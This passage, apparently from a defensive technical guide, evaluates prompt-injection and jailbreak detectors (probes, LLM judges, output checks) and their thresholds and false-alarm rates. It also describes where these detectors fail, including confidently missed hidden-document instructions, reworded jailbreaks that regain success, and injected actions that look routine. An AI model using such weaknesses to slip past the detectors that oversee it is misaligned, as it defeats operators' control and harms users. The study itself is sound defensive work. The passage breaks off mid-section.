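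Fomin compared the probe with other detectors at equal false positive rates, testing it each time on a dataset he had left out of its training. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and the probe caught 20.4%. At 4.4%, the probe caught 62.7% of jailbreaks, about the same as a Llama judge's 60.0%, but it caught 64.9% of indirect injections while the judge caught 7.1%. That judge had the weakest of the four sets of instructions. The gap was smaller when the judge's instructions included three worked examples, with the probe catching 68.2% of indirect injections and the judge 46.0%.

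According to the paper's introduction, probes perform best on indirect attacks at matched false positive rates. Its table shows an exception at the strictest setting, where Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% and the probe caught 20.5%. A travel agency that mainly wants to stop customers' DAN prompts, and can tolerate very few false alarms, would have done better in this test with Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier that is free to use.

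A probe needs access to the model's vectors while the model is running. A company that hosts an open model can read them, but a customer who rents a closed model normally receives only text. The provider can run probes on its own model, and Fomin cites the work on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an effort to make this practical. Customers can also run a smaller open model alongside the closed one to get vectors for a probe. This companion has to process every prompt, and its vectors reflect its own handling of the text, which may differ from the main model's. The choice of companion can greatly affect detection. On one set of attacks hidden in tool results, Fomin's method detected 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with a smaller Qwen model.

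The probe's output is a single number, which doesn't explain why it raised an alarm. Fomin therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, which people can try to label. He tested it on a prompt that asks the model to play an AI from a world without restrictions. The features that contributed most to the alarm included "toxic roleplay" and "dual-mode jailbreaks", which seem right. But the third-largest contributor was a feature labelled as non-English or encoded text, although the prompt was in plain English. An analyst could use such labels as clues, but shouldn't present them to a customer as the reason for a block.

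### Internal detectors at realistic false alarm rates

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined whether detectors of this kind still work when an operator can accept few false alarms. (AUROC is another name for the AUC.) They tested four detectors that use internal signals: a logistic-regression probe, MTK, GradSafe and HiddenDetect. MTK compares a prompt's vectors, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 stored harmless and malicious examples. GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how the model's weights would change in training on the prompt. HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal. The researchers ran each detector on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against 12 families of published jailbreaks that had not been adjusted to get past the detectors.

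Each threshold was first set to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, MTK's false positive rate was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model, and the simple probe's was 12.4% to 19.8%. Real users' messages get higher scores than tidy instructions, so more of them exceed the threshold.

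Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed more attacks. The probe's average detection rate over the 12 families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, another open model. At a 1% false positive rate, no internal detector had an average detection rate above 41.6% on any model. MTK caught only 17.4% of attacks on Llama-3 at that false positive rate, despite an AUC of 0.962.

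Detection rates differed widely between the jailbreak families included in the averages. The family closest to DAN is a set of 80 jailbreaks that people had shared online. With the threshold set for 5% on ToxicChat, MTK caught 72.5% of them on Vicuna and at least 93.8% on the other three models. Its results varied more on AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreak templates. MTK caught 95.6% of AutoDAN's prompts on Llama-3 but only 10.8% on Mistral. A detector that uses a model's internal state can therefore still miss a reworded attack.

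Tehabsim and colleagues also showed that MTK's detection depends on its stored examples. On Llama-3 it caught 0.2% of attacks from SAA, a family that adds an unusual string of text to a harmful request. When the researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling SAA, MTK caught every SAA attack, but average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral the same change lowered detection of SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An engineer who adds examples of a newly discovered jailbreak should therefore retest the detector on all the older jailbreaks.

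These models are small and several years old, and two of the detectors were partly the researchers' own adaptations, so the exact percentages won't apply to current systems. The results still show why a buyer needs more from a vendor than a high AUC.

### Checking the answer

An output check runs after the model has written its answer. A content filter or a second model checks either the answer alone or the user's question and the answer together. Including the question is usually more informative, because an answer like "Yes, use the second one" could be harmless or dangerous depending on what was asked. But it also exposes the filter or second model to any instructions the attacker has put in the question.

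Output checks have an advantage over input detection because a successful jailbreak has to produce the forbidden answer. Users can ask for a scam email through a new character, an imaginary world or a supposed developer mode, but if the model complies, the result is still a scam email. An output check can catch it even if nobody has seen the prompt's wording before. GuardrailAgent found new examples for its store this way.

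This works only if the checker can recognise the answer as forbidden. For example, a general filter for harmful content isn't designed to block the solution to an equation, even when a maths tutor's rules forbid giving it. A judge would need those rules, and probably the student's question, to identify the problem.

Judging harm is also unreliable. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 answers that an automated grader had labelled harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. An output check with similar standards to the grader's might block many answers that sound alarming but contain nothing useful to a criminal. A company may still want to block them, but the number of blocked answers would then overstate the harm prevented.

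*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) says that a second model can detect partial compliance, where an answer gives some of what the attacker wanted. It also warns against using the same model to write and judge the answer, because it may rationalise its own unsafe output.

Output checking does little against an injected action that looks ordinary. Hidden text on a hotel's web page can make the travel agency's assistant pay a refund or forward a booking, tasks it performs every day. The action is harmful because the customer didn't ask for it, and a checker that looks for harmful content has no evidence of that.

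Biswas found a similar weakness in detectors that check the input. He compared injections that insert scams or misinformation with injections that change the model's behaviour without adding harmful content, for example by making it reply in another language. The Qwen judge missed 46.7% of the harmful-content injections and 80.5% of the others. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 21.7% and 69.3% respectively. Biswas didn't test output checks, but one that looks for recognisable harm would probably have the same difficulty. A better check for actions is to compare each one with the customer's original request and enforce fixed limits such as the cap on refunds.

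### Comparing cost, delay, access and explanations

A judge's cost and delay depend mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that its small text classifier takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than language models on the same hardware. This implies that a language model takes about 20 seconds per verdict. However, the two models tested as judges, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had better F1 scores than the classifier. On suitable hardware, the judges in Singapore took 1.4 to 5.9 seconds.

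| | Text-only detector | Second model as judge | Activation probe | Output check by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | Very low | A model call to process the policy and the prompt | Almost nothing if the company hosts the model; otherwise the cost of a companion model | A model call to process the policy, the answer and often the question |
| Added delay | Usually under 0.1 seconds | From about half a second to several seconds | Almost none, or the time a companion model needs | Similar to a judge, plus any wait for the answer to be complete |
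| Access needed | The prompt's text | The prompt's text; token probabilities for a fine score | The model's internal vectors | The answer, before the user receives it |
| Explanation of an alarm | The matching rule or stored attack; a classifier gives only a score | A written reason, which may be wrong | A score; extra tools may suggest features | A written reason that can point to part of the answer |

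The judge's written reasons are convenient for staff who review alarms, but *GuardNet* warns that a language model may invent a justification for its verdict. Le and colleagues found that the same input could get different verdicts on different runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. A reviewer checking why a customer was blocked should consult the stored verdict, because rerunning the judge may not reproduce it.

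A company can reduce the cost of judging prompts by checking them all with a cheap model and using an expensive one only for those it flags. Heimann and colleagues, who work for the contract-review company Ivo AI, tried this with hidden instructions in contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked every passage, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the ones Haiku flagged. The combination cost 6.5 times less than using Opus alone, caught 90% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on clean contracts. Haiku alone had wrongly flagged 80% of the contracts containing a harmless request that AI reviewers mention the effective date, but the combination flagged none of them.

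Heimann and colleagues didn't measure the delay, which matters more in a live chat than in contract review. The arrangement also can't recover anything the first model misses, because Opus receives only the passages that Haiku has flagged. A company that put a text classifier in front of a judge to save money would have the same problem. Prompt Guard would have passed only 15.7% of the disguised attacks in Singapore's test to the judge.

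## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives a typical example in which a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the assistant is about to look it up. The detector's confidence that this action doesn't fit the request is 0.1, below the configured threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail does not flag it. The operator chooses the threshold, which determines how many attacks get through and how many harmless requests the guardrail interrupts.

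### How many alarms are real

Suppose a large travel agency's assistant receives 100,000 prompts a day, and 100 of them are jailbreaks. The share of attacks, *p*, is then 0.001. A detector with detection rate *d* flags 100 × *d* of the jailbreaks, and with false positive rate *f* it also flags 99,900 × *f* of the harmless prompts. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives the precision:

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

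The total number of prompts cancels out, so a small agency with the same three rates would have the same share of real alarms.

Fomin's tests on public datasets give realistic values for *d* and *f*. Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. In the agency's traffic, it would catch about 49 jailbreaks a day and raise about 400 false alarms, so roughly 11% of its alarms would be real. Fomin's activation probe, with its threshold at 0.9, caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. In the same traffic, it would catch about 60 jailbreaks a day and raise about 3,700 false alarms, so under 2% of its alarms would be real.

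Harmless prompts outnumber jailbreaks by 999 to 1, so even false positive rates that sound as low as these two can produce many false alarms. For half of Prompt Guard 2's alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than about one harmless prompt in 2,000. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns, for the same reason, that even a modest false positive rate can make a safeguard unusable.

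The agency probably doesn't know how many jailbreaks it receives, and the answer matters a great deal:

| Jailbreaks per 100,000 prompts | Prompt Guard 2: alarms that are real | Probe: alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 14% |

If a new DAN prompt went viral and customers started trying it, the share of alarms that were real could rise sharply without any improvement in the detector. It would fall again when customers lost interest.

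The benchmark rates may not match the agency's traffic either. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of the tidy instructions in the Dolly collection but 17.4% of the emails in the Enron archive. On 100,000 harmless messages, those rates would produce 400 and 17,400 false alarms. Customers' messages to a travel agency are not much like either collection, so the agency has to measure its own rate.

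### The price of catching more attacks

With the probe instead of Prompt Guard 2, the agency would catch 11 more jailbreaks a day and get about 3,300 more false alarms, or 300 for each additional jailbreak. This is worthwhile only if a missed jailbreak does at least 300 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems unlikely if the worst result is an embarrassing reply that one customer posts online, but it could be true if someone uses a jailbreak to get a large refund.

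The harm from a false alarm depends on what the guardrail does. Logging a harmless prompt does almost no harm, while blocking it may lose a customer. If an employee spends two minutes reviewing each alarm, Prompt Guard 2's alarms, about 450 a day, would take 15 hours, which two people could manage. The probe's alarms would take 125 hours a day, or about 16 people. Employees who find that 98 of every 100 alarms are false may start dismissing them without reading them.

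Two detectors in Fomin's study, ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2, show how far apart the settings of similar products can be. Fomin ran both as supplied:

| | Harmless prompts flagged | Indirect injections caught | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 4.2% | 8.0% | 73.6% |
| Deepset v2 | 82.4% | over 99.9% | 96.6% |

Deepset's detector has an overall detection rate of 99.8%, but it would flag about 82,000 of the agency's harmless prompts every day. Blocking every prompt would give a similar result. ProtectAI's detector is usable for jailbreaks, although it would raise about 4,200 false alarms while catching 74 jailbreaks. It is close to useless for indirect injection, because it caught only 8% of the injections, and flagging 4.2% of all texts at random would catch 4.2% of them.

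A buyer could try raising Deepset's threshold to reduce the false alarms. Fomin tested each product at only one setting, so his results don't show how many attacks Deepset would still catch at a higher threshold.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Some users get more false alarms than others. A novelist may ask for dialogue in which a robot disobeys its makers, a security analyst may paste in a suspicious email and ask what it is meant to do, and a teacher preparing a lesson on how people trick chatbots may quote a DAN prompt. Their messages contain words that attackers use, so a detector may flag them repeatedly while most other customers never have a problem. Even if the average false positive rate is 0.4%, the rate for these people could be much higher.

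*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a test for this kind of mistake. Li and Liu compared word frequencies in collections of attacks and ordinary prompts, and picked out the words that rank much higher among the attacks. A language model removed irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise scored the rest, which left 113 trigger words such as "ignore". Li and Liu then had the language model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, with 113 sentences at each level, and checked all 339 by hand. The topics include everyday questions, programming and fiction, and some sentences are in languages other than English.

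All the sentences are harmless, so every alarm is a mistake. Four open detectors, including the first Prompt Guard and those from ProtectAI and Deepset, each flagged more than 40% of the sentences, leaving their accuracy below 60%. In one example, a user asks whether it is all right to ignore a warning in their code. ProtectAI's detector gave most of its attention to the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

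Li and Liu describe an accuracy of 60% on NotInject as close to random guessing, which isn't quite the right comparison because a detector that never raises an alarm would get 100% on its harmless sentences. The result is therefore informative only alongside a detection rate. In the same study, Lakera Guard and Meta's content filter Llama Guard 3 did much better on the harmless sentences but missed more attacks.

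Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but they still make more when a sentence has more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Qwen3Guard, another guard model, flagged none of the first group and four of the second. The threshold matters too. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in an ordinary collection, then ran the detectors on NotInject at the same thresholds. ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of the NotInject sentences, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 19%, and the smaller one flagged 13%.

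A company can reduce the bias by retraining the detector. Li and Liu ran their own detector on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens and added them to the training data. The retrained detector's accuracy, averaged over attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject, was over 83%, about 20 percentage points above the next-best open detector (a relative gain of 30.8%). The comparison favours their detector, because they made the extra training sentences in much the same way as the test sentences. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, renames the detector.

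PIGuard did much worse on text that its training hadn't prepared it for. Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the output of an agent's tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. To get outputs certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in the AgentDojo collection with no attack present. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these outputs. It gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to an output that contained only a short message confirming a new password.

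A task usually needs several tool calls, and one false alarm can stop it. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69.1% of the 97 tasks. It had flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails, so a company that tested it on emails would have had no warning. Both Prompt Guard 2 models flagged less than 1% of the tool outputs. The detectors that raised the most false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to do so on a second collection of customer-service tasks, so a quick test on harmless tool outputs should predict later false alarms fairly well.

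Some of these alarms come from the format of the text. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate at its usual threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate barely changed. An agency could try this before changing the threshold.

The main model can have the same bias if it was trained to resist attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding a single trigger token to harmless text raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%. The main model could therefore refuse a novelist's prompt even after the detector allowed it.

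### Attacks with confidently harmless scores

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks only if the missed ones score just below it. This depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the scores match the actual share of prompts that are attacks. With a well-calibrated detector, about 80% of prompts that score 0.8 are attacks, and almost none that score 0.001 are.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and both Prompt Guard 2 models, keeping each threshold fixed while he changed the kind of attack. Flagging only 1% of ordinary harmless prompts required thresholds of 0.028 for ProtectAI and 0.004 and 0.021 for the larger and smaller Prompt Guard 2 models, all far below the usual default of 0.5. Even so, the attacks that the detectors missed had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007.

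Part of this result follows from the method. If the threshold is 0.004, every missed attack must score below 0.004, so the misses will always look like high-confidence errors. Biswas acknowledges this and points out that the average missed attack scored 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold. An operator who lowered a threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would catch almost none of these attacks.

The detectors did well on the attacks most like DAN prompts. On a collection of jailbreaks that includes many role-play prompts, ProtectAI missed 14%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model 1% and the smaller one 8%. But with its low threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model also flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts in the same collection, although Biswas had set that threshold to flag 1%. At those rates it would catch 99 of the travel agency's 100 jailbreaks and raise about 16,600 false alarms.

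Instructions hidden in documents were much harder to detect, and a better threshold didn't help. Biswas reset each threshold using the harmless documents themselves, again allowing 1% false alarms. ProtectAI had scored some harmless documents so high that its threshold rose to 1.000, and it then missed more than 98% of the hidden instructions. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 68% of the instructions that inserted scams or misinformation and 96% of those that only changed the model's behaviour. On the second kind, the three detectors had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.63, so they ranked an attack above a harmless document only about half the time, and no threshold could reliably separate the two.

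The Qwen judge missed 80.5% of the instructions that changed the model's behaviour, but its problem was easier to fix. Its AUC on them was 0.909, meaning the attacks tended to score higher than harmless documents. Biswas had set the threshold on ordinary prompts, and it was too high for these attacks. At that threshold the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so an operator would have had room to lower it.

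Calibration error, a common summary of calibration, can hide attacks that a detector confidently misses. It groups prompts with similar scores, compares each group's average score with its actual share of attacks, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A useless detector that gave all of the agency's 100,000 prompts a score of 0 would have a calibration error of only 0.001, because the true share of attacks is 0.001. On the 100 jailbreaks alone, its error would be 1, the worst possible. In Biswas's test of documents with scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a calibration error of 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone.

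Sending uncertain cases to an employee doesn't solve the problem either. AWS's example of blocking high scores and reviewing middle ones works for attacks that get middle scores, but the missed attacks have the same scores as a question about luggage. The missed attacks also aren't weaker than the detected ones. When Biswas ran the hidden instructions on a small language model, those that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had missed worked 44% of the time, and those it had caught worked 37% of the time, a difference that could be chance.

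Spot checks of unflagged messages would find very few jailbreaks. If Prompt Guard 2 missed 51 of the agency's 100 jailbreaks, an employee who read 1,000 random unflagged prompts a day would find one about every two days. A second detector that uses a different method, or a firm limit on what the assistant can do, is a better use of the money.

### Results without a threshold

Vendors often publish detection rates that a customer can't reproduce. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticize the practices of choosing a separate threshold for each test dataset and publishing a detection rate without stating the threshold or false positive rate. In the rival results they collected, developers and researchers published the false positive rate less often than any other measure.

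Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset can make a big difference to a detector's measured results. The best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A vendor could report the best result on each dataset, but a live chatbot receives all kinds of messages mixed together, and its operator has to set the threshold before knowing which ones are attacks.

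Goehausen and Sousa instead used one threshold on all 16 of their public datasets, chosen to keep false positives at or below 1% overall. They say that above roughly this rate, operators report alert fatigue and start to ignore or bypass the detector. Gate AI caught 95.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and 98.9% at a rate of 4.2%. In the travel agency's traffic, the 4.2% setting would catch three or four more jailbreaks and add about 3,200 false alarms each day.

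Both researchers work for Constellation Network, the company behind Gate AI, and their own comparisons have the problem to some extent. They compared Gate AI with each rival by resetting its threshold on each dataset to match the rival's false positive rate, and they chose that threshold using the same prompts they then scored it on. They concede that this makes their product look slightly better.

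Their precision of 99.6% is so high because attacks make up about 73% of the test prompts, a share that follows from the paper's baseline scores. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, the formula gives a precision of about 9% for the same detector at the same threshold. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* advertises a "1-in-100 false-alarm cap", which means that the detector flags one harmless prompt in 100. A buyer could misread this as one false alarm in every 100 alarms, but at the travel agency more than nine alarms in ten would be false.

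Lakera has advertised a false positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. According to Goehausen and Sousa, this figure comes from Lakera's internal benchmark, with the detector tuned for each customer. They also cite Li and Liu, who found that Lakera Guard flagged about 12% of the NotInject sentences. The two figures are compatible because NotInject is deliberately difficult, but a buyer who expects the lower rate should ask to test the product both before and after tuning.

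*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for prompt-injection detectors, cautions that two products may perform differently at their default settings because their makers chose different thresholds, not because one detector works better. Comparing AUCs avoids this problem, but a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at low false positive rates. The most useful figure for a buyer is therefore the detection rate at a false positive rate the company can tolerate.

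### Choosing a threshold from the company's own messages

The travel agency can start with the number of false alarms its staff can handle. If they can review 100 a day, the false positive rate has to be about 0.1%. The agency then runs the detector in logging-only mode, collects the scores of harmless messages, and sets the threshold so that only one in 1,000 of those messages scores above it.

Measuring a low false positive rate takes more harmless messages than people might expect. If a detector flags four of 1,000 harmless messages, its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%. If it flags 40 of 10,000, the range narrows to roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Biswas set his thresholds on 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on about four prompts with unusually high scores. This may be one reason the thresholds worked so poorly on other collections.

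An employee should read the highest-scoring messages before the agency sets the threshold, because some will be real jailbreaks. If 10 of the 10,000 messages are jailbreaks and the agency counts them as harmless, it may set the threshold too high and miss similar ones later. Messages from novelists and teachers should stay in the sample, even though they raise the false positive rate, because these people will keep using the assistant. Documents and tool results need their own samples and probably their own thresholds.

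The agency can also use different thresholds for different tasks. Suppose that 1,000 of the day's prompts ask for refunds, and 20 of these are jailbreaks. At the rates Fomin measured, Prompt Guard 2 would catch about 10 of the 20 with 4 false alarms. The probe would catch about 12 with 36 false alarms, and one employee could review all 48 alarms in just over an hour and a half. The probe's 3.7% false positive rate would overwhelm the staff if it applied to every chat, but they could handle it for refund requests alone.

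## Testing the detector on wording it has not seen

A company sets its detection threshold from test results, and most tests use attacks from the same collections that supplied the detector's training data. A customer who rewrites a DAN prompt next month will use wording that is in neither the training data nor the test. To estimate how the detector will perform on such prompts, the company needs test attacks that differ from the training examples about as much as those prompts will.

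### The defences of 2023

Shen and colleagues ran into this problem early, when their jailbreaks got answers from the GPT-3.5 of March 2023 68.5% of the time. The questions came from 13 forbidden areas, such as fraud, malware and legal advice. None of the three external safeguards they tried lowered that average by as much as ten points, though one did much better against the most successful prompt:

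| Safeguard | Text it checked | Fall in average success | Fall for the most successful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | The reply | 9.1 points | 43.1 points |
| OpenChatKit's moderation model | The question and the reply | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | The question | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |

NeMo Guardrails used a second model to check whether each question broke the rules. For this the researchers chose the March 2023 GPT-3.5, the same model that the jailbreaks had already got past. OpenAI's service performed best, possibly because the most successful prompt produced more openly harmful replies, but that prompt still worked more than half the time with the service in place.

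An update to the model had a much larger effect. The jailbreaks' average success rate barely changed in June 2023 (67.1%), then fell to 10.3% with the November version. Without any jailbreak, the November version answered 41.6% of the same questions, because it didn't treat many of them, such as requests for financial advice, as forbidden. Adding a jailbreak therefore made an answer less likely. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the old prompts, which shows that it was the jailbreak's wording, not the question, that triggered the refusal. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

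The researchers tried six automatic methods of rewording the prompts. One brought the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% back up to 85.7%, while the weakest raised it only to 51.7%. The average over all the prompts rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, still slightly below the rate for asking without a jailbreak prompt. So rewording made the best prompts effective again, though not the typical one, and an attacker needs only one that works. On average, a prompt beat its previous success rate after fewer than ten rewordings.

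The chatbots and detectors of 2023 are out of date, and some detectors now catch the old prompts reliably. Chang and colleagues report that their complete system caught all the fixed jailbreak templates and every attack from AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, two programs that generate variations on such templates. But progress has been uneven. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on several hundred prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues. On average, the models missed 45.9% of these prompts, even though people had posted them online two to three years earlier.

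### Leaving out a whole dataset

The best modern evidence on unfamiliar wording is *When Benchmarks Lie*, which Fomin presented at a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. He combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He then used it to train and test activation probes.

The usual way to test a detector is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains the detector on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been the test set. No entry is in both the training set and the test set at once, but both sets contain prompts from every dataset. If all the attacks in a dataset share a format, the detector can learn that format in training and use it to identify attacks in the test.

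In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains the detector on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two datasets built around the same password game, so he had 17 rounds. A travel agency could do the same with jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and FlowGPT. One round would train the detector on Discord and FlowGPT prompts and test it on Reddit prompts. This is stricter than ordinary cross-validation, where the detector would already have trained on other Reddit prompts.

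The difference was large on all four of the language models he used for the full comparison:

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, a small discrepancy in the paper.) With Llama-3.1-8B, an AUC of 0.912 means that a harmless prompt outscored an attack in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%, a factor of 22. Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem, since activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also gave an AUC of only 0.910 when the dataset was left out.

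The official test sets that come with some of the datasets are no more reliable. The Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUC of 0.997 on these because the test prompts came from the same makers as the training prompts. When Fomin left the password game out of training, accuracy on it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. The false positive rate on the Enron emails was under 1% on their official test set, but 17.4% when he left them out of training. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points on one mixed collection of attacks and harmless prompts, and by only 1.2 on another. A buyer could not have predicted from the cross-validation scores which collection would cause trouble.

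Part of the fall in AUC may come from the way Fomin combined the rounds. Each round trains a new probe, and the combined AUC compares attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another, even though the two probes' scores may not be comparable. A company running a single detector wouldn't have that problem. But detection was also weak within some single datasets, where one probe scored every prompt. The AUC for single datasets ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655, and the lowest was for a collection of instructions planted in emails, code and tables.

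### Evidence that detectors learn the source

One reason for the gap may be that a prompt's source is easy to recognise. Fomin's classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the leave-out test contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly.

The gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points when Fomin looked only at datasets that contain both kinds of prompt and left out one that is 95% attacks, which left five. This suggests that the gap is not just a fault of the 11 datasets.

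He also tried to remove the clues about which dataset a prompt came from. The vectors that a probe uses have thousands of dimensions, and he deleted from every prompt's vector the 16 directions that best separate the datasets. The probe's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, although it rose by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails and fell by 34.4 on attacks hidden in tool results. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy should not have fallen if the deleted directions had held only clues about the source, so they seem to overlap with the directions that identify an attack. This would explain why the clues are hard to remove. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

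A detector's score on familiar sources was a poor guide to its score on new ones, though these experiments don't prove that the clues cause the gap.

A harder test removes a whole category of attack from training. When the probe had trained on no openly harmful requests, its accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks, the same test lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%. Training on one of the two jailbreak collections apparently helped the probe very little with the other, so a company can't assume that adding another public set of jailbreaks will prepare its detector for the next one.

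### Detection rates by kind of attack

Fomin compared his probe with Prompt Guard 2, Meta's content filter Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B acting as a judge with a plain request for a verdict. The probe's figures come from the leave-out test, at two thresholds:

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama judge | Probe at 0.5 | Probe at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% | 64.7% |
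| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Attacks in tool results | Not tested | Not tested | 21.5% | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% | 68.7% |
| Mixed collections | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 83.3% | 74.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

The columns have different false positive rates, so the detector with the highest number in a row isn't necessarily the best. When set to Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught less than half as many jailbreaks as Prompt Guard 2 did. The contrast within the Llama Guard column is more informative. Llama Guard caught nearly every openly harmful request but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks, as one would expect of a filter that classifies text by subject.

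Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction is doubtful evidence that it recognises these attacks. Every example begins with the same system prompt, which emphatically forbids the model to reveal a secret word, and Fomin gave Prompt Guard 2 the whole conversation as one text. A detector that flagged the system prompt would score 100% without recognising any attack. Fomin could have checked for this by adding harmless questions under the same system prompt. The two other text classifiers in the study, from ProtectAI and Deepset, also scored 100% on these examples.

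The category averages also hide a lot of variation. The probe's accuracy was 78.6% on a collection of mostly role-play jailbreaks and 55.8% on a multilingual one. Every test dataset was new to the probe, but some may not have been new to Prompt Guard 2, because Meta trained it partly on public sets of jailbreaks. Its score of 48.5% could be somewhat higher than it would get on new prompts.

Fomin's employer, Zenity, sells security for AI agents, and his method looks best in the table on attacks against agents. His main finding is less suspect because it counts against his own detector as much as anyone's. He acknowledges that the result depends on which datasets he chose, and that leaving one out is too easy a test if several share the same patterns. He also acknowledges that he offers no remedy for the gap, and that he tested unfamiliar prompts that already exist, not prompts that an attacker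 changes in response to the detector.

### A reported fall from 91% to 24%

Two illustrations in Young's study contrast 91% accuracy on public prompts with 24% on novel ones, but no model in the study produced both figures. A model that did would have performed far worse than anything Fomin found. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on novel ones. The 24% matches NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, which scored only 64.8% on public prompts.

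The two sets also have very different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 novel ones. A guard model that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the novel set, a drop of 31 points even though it treated both sets the same way.

The paper's totals make it possible to work out detection rates for the harmful prompts alone. The last two columns below are ranges, because the paper doesn't say how each model did on the 10 harmless novel prompts:

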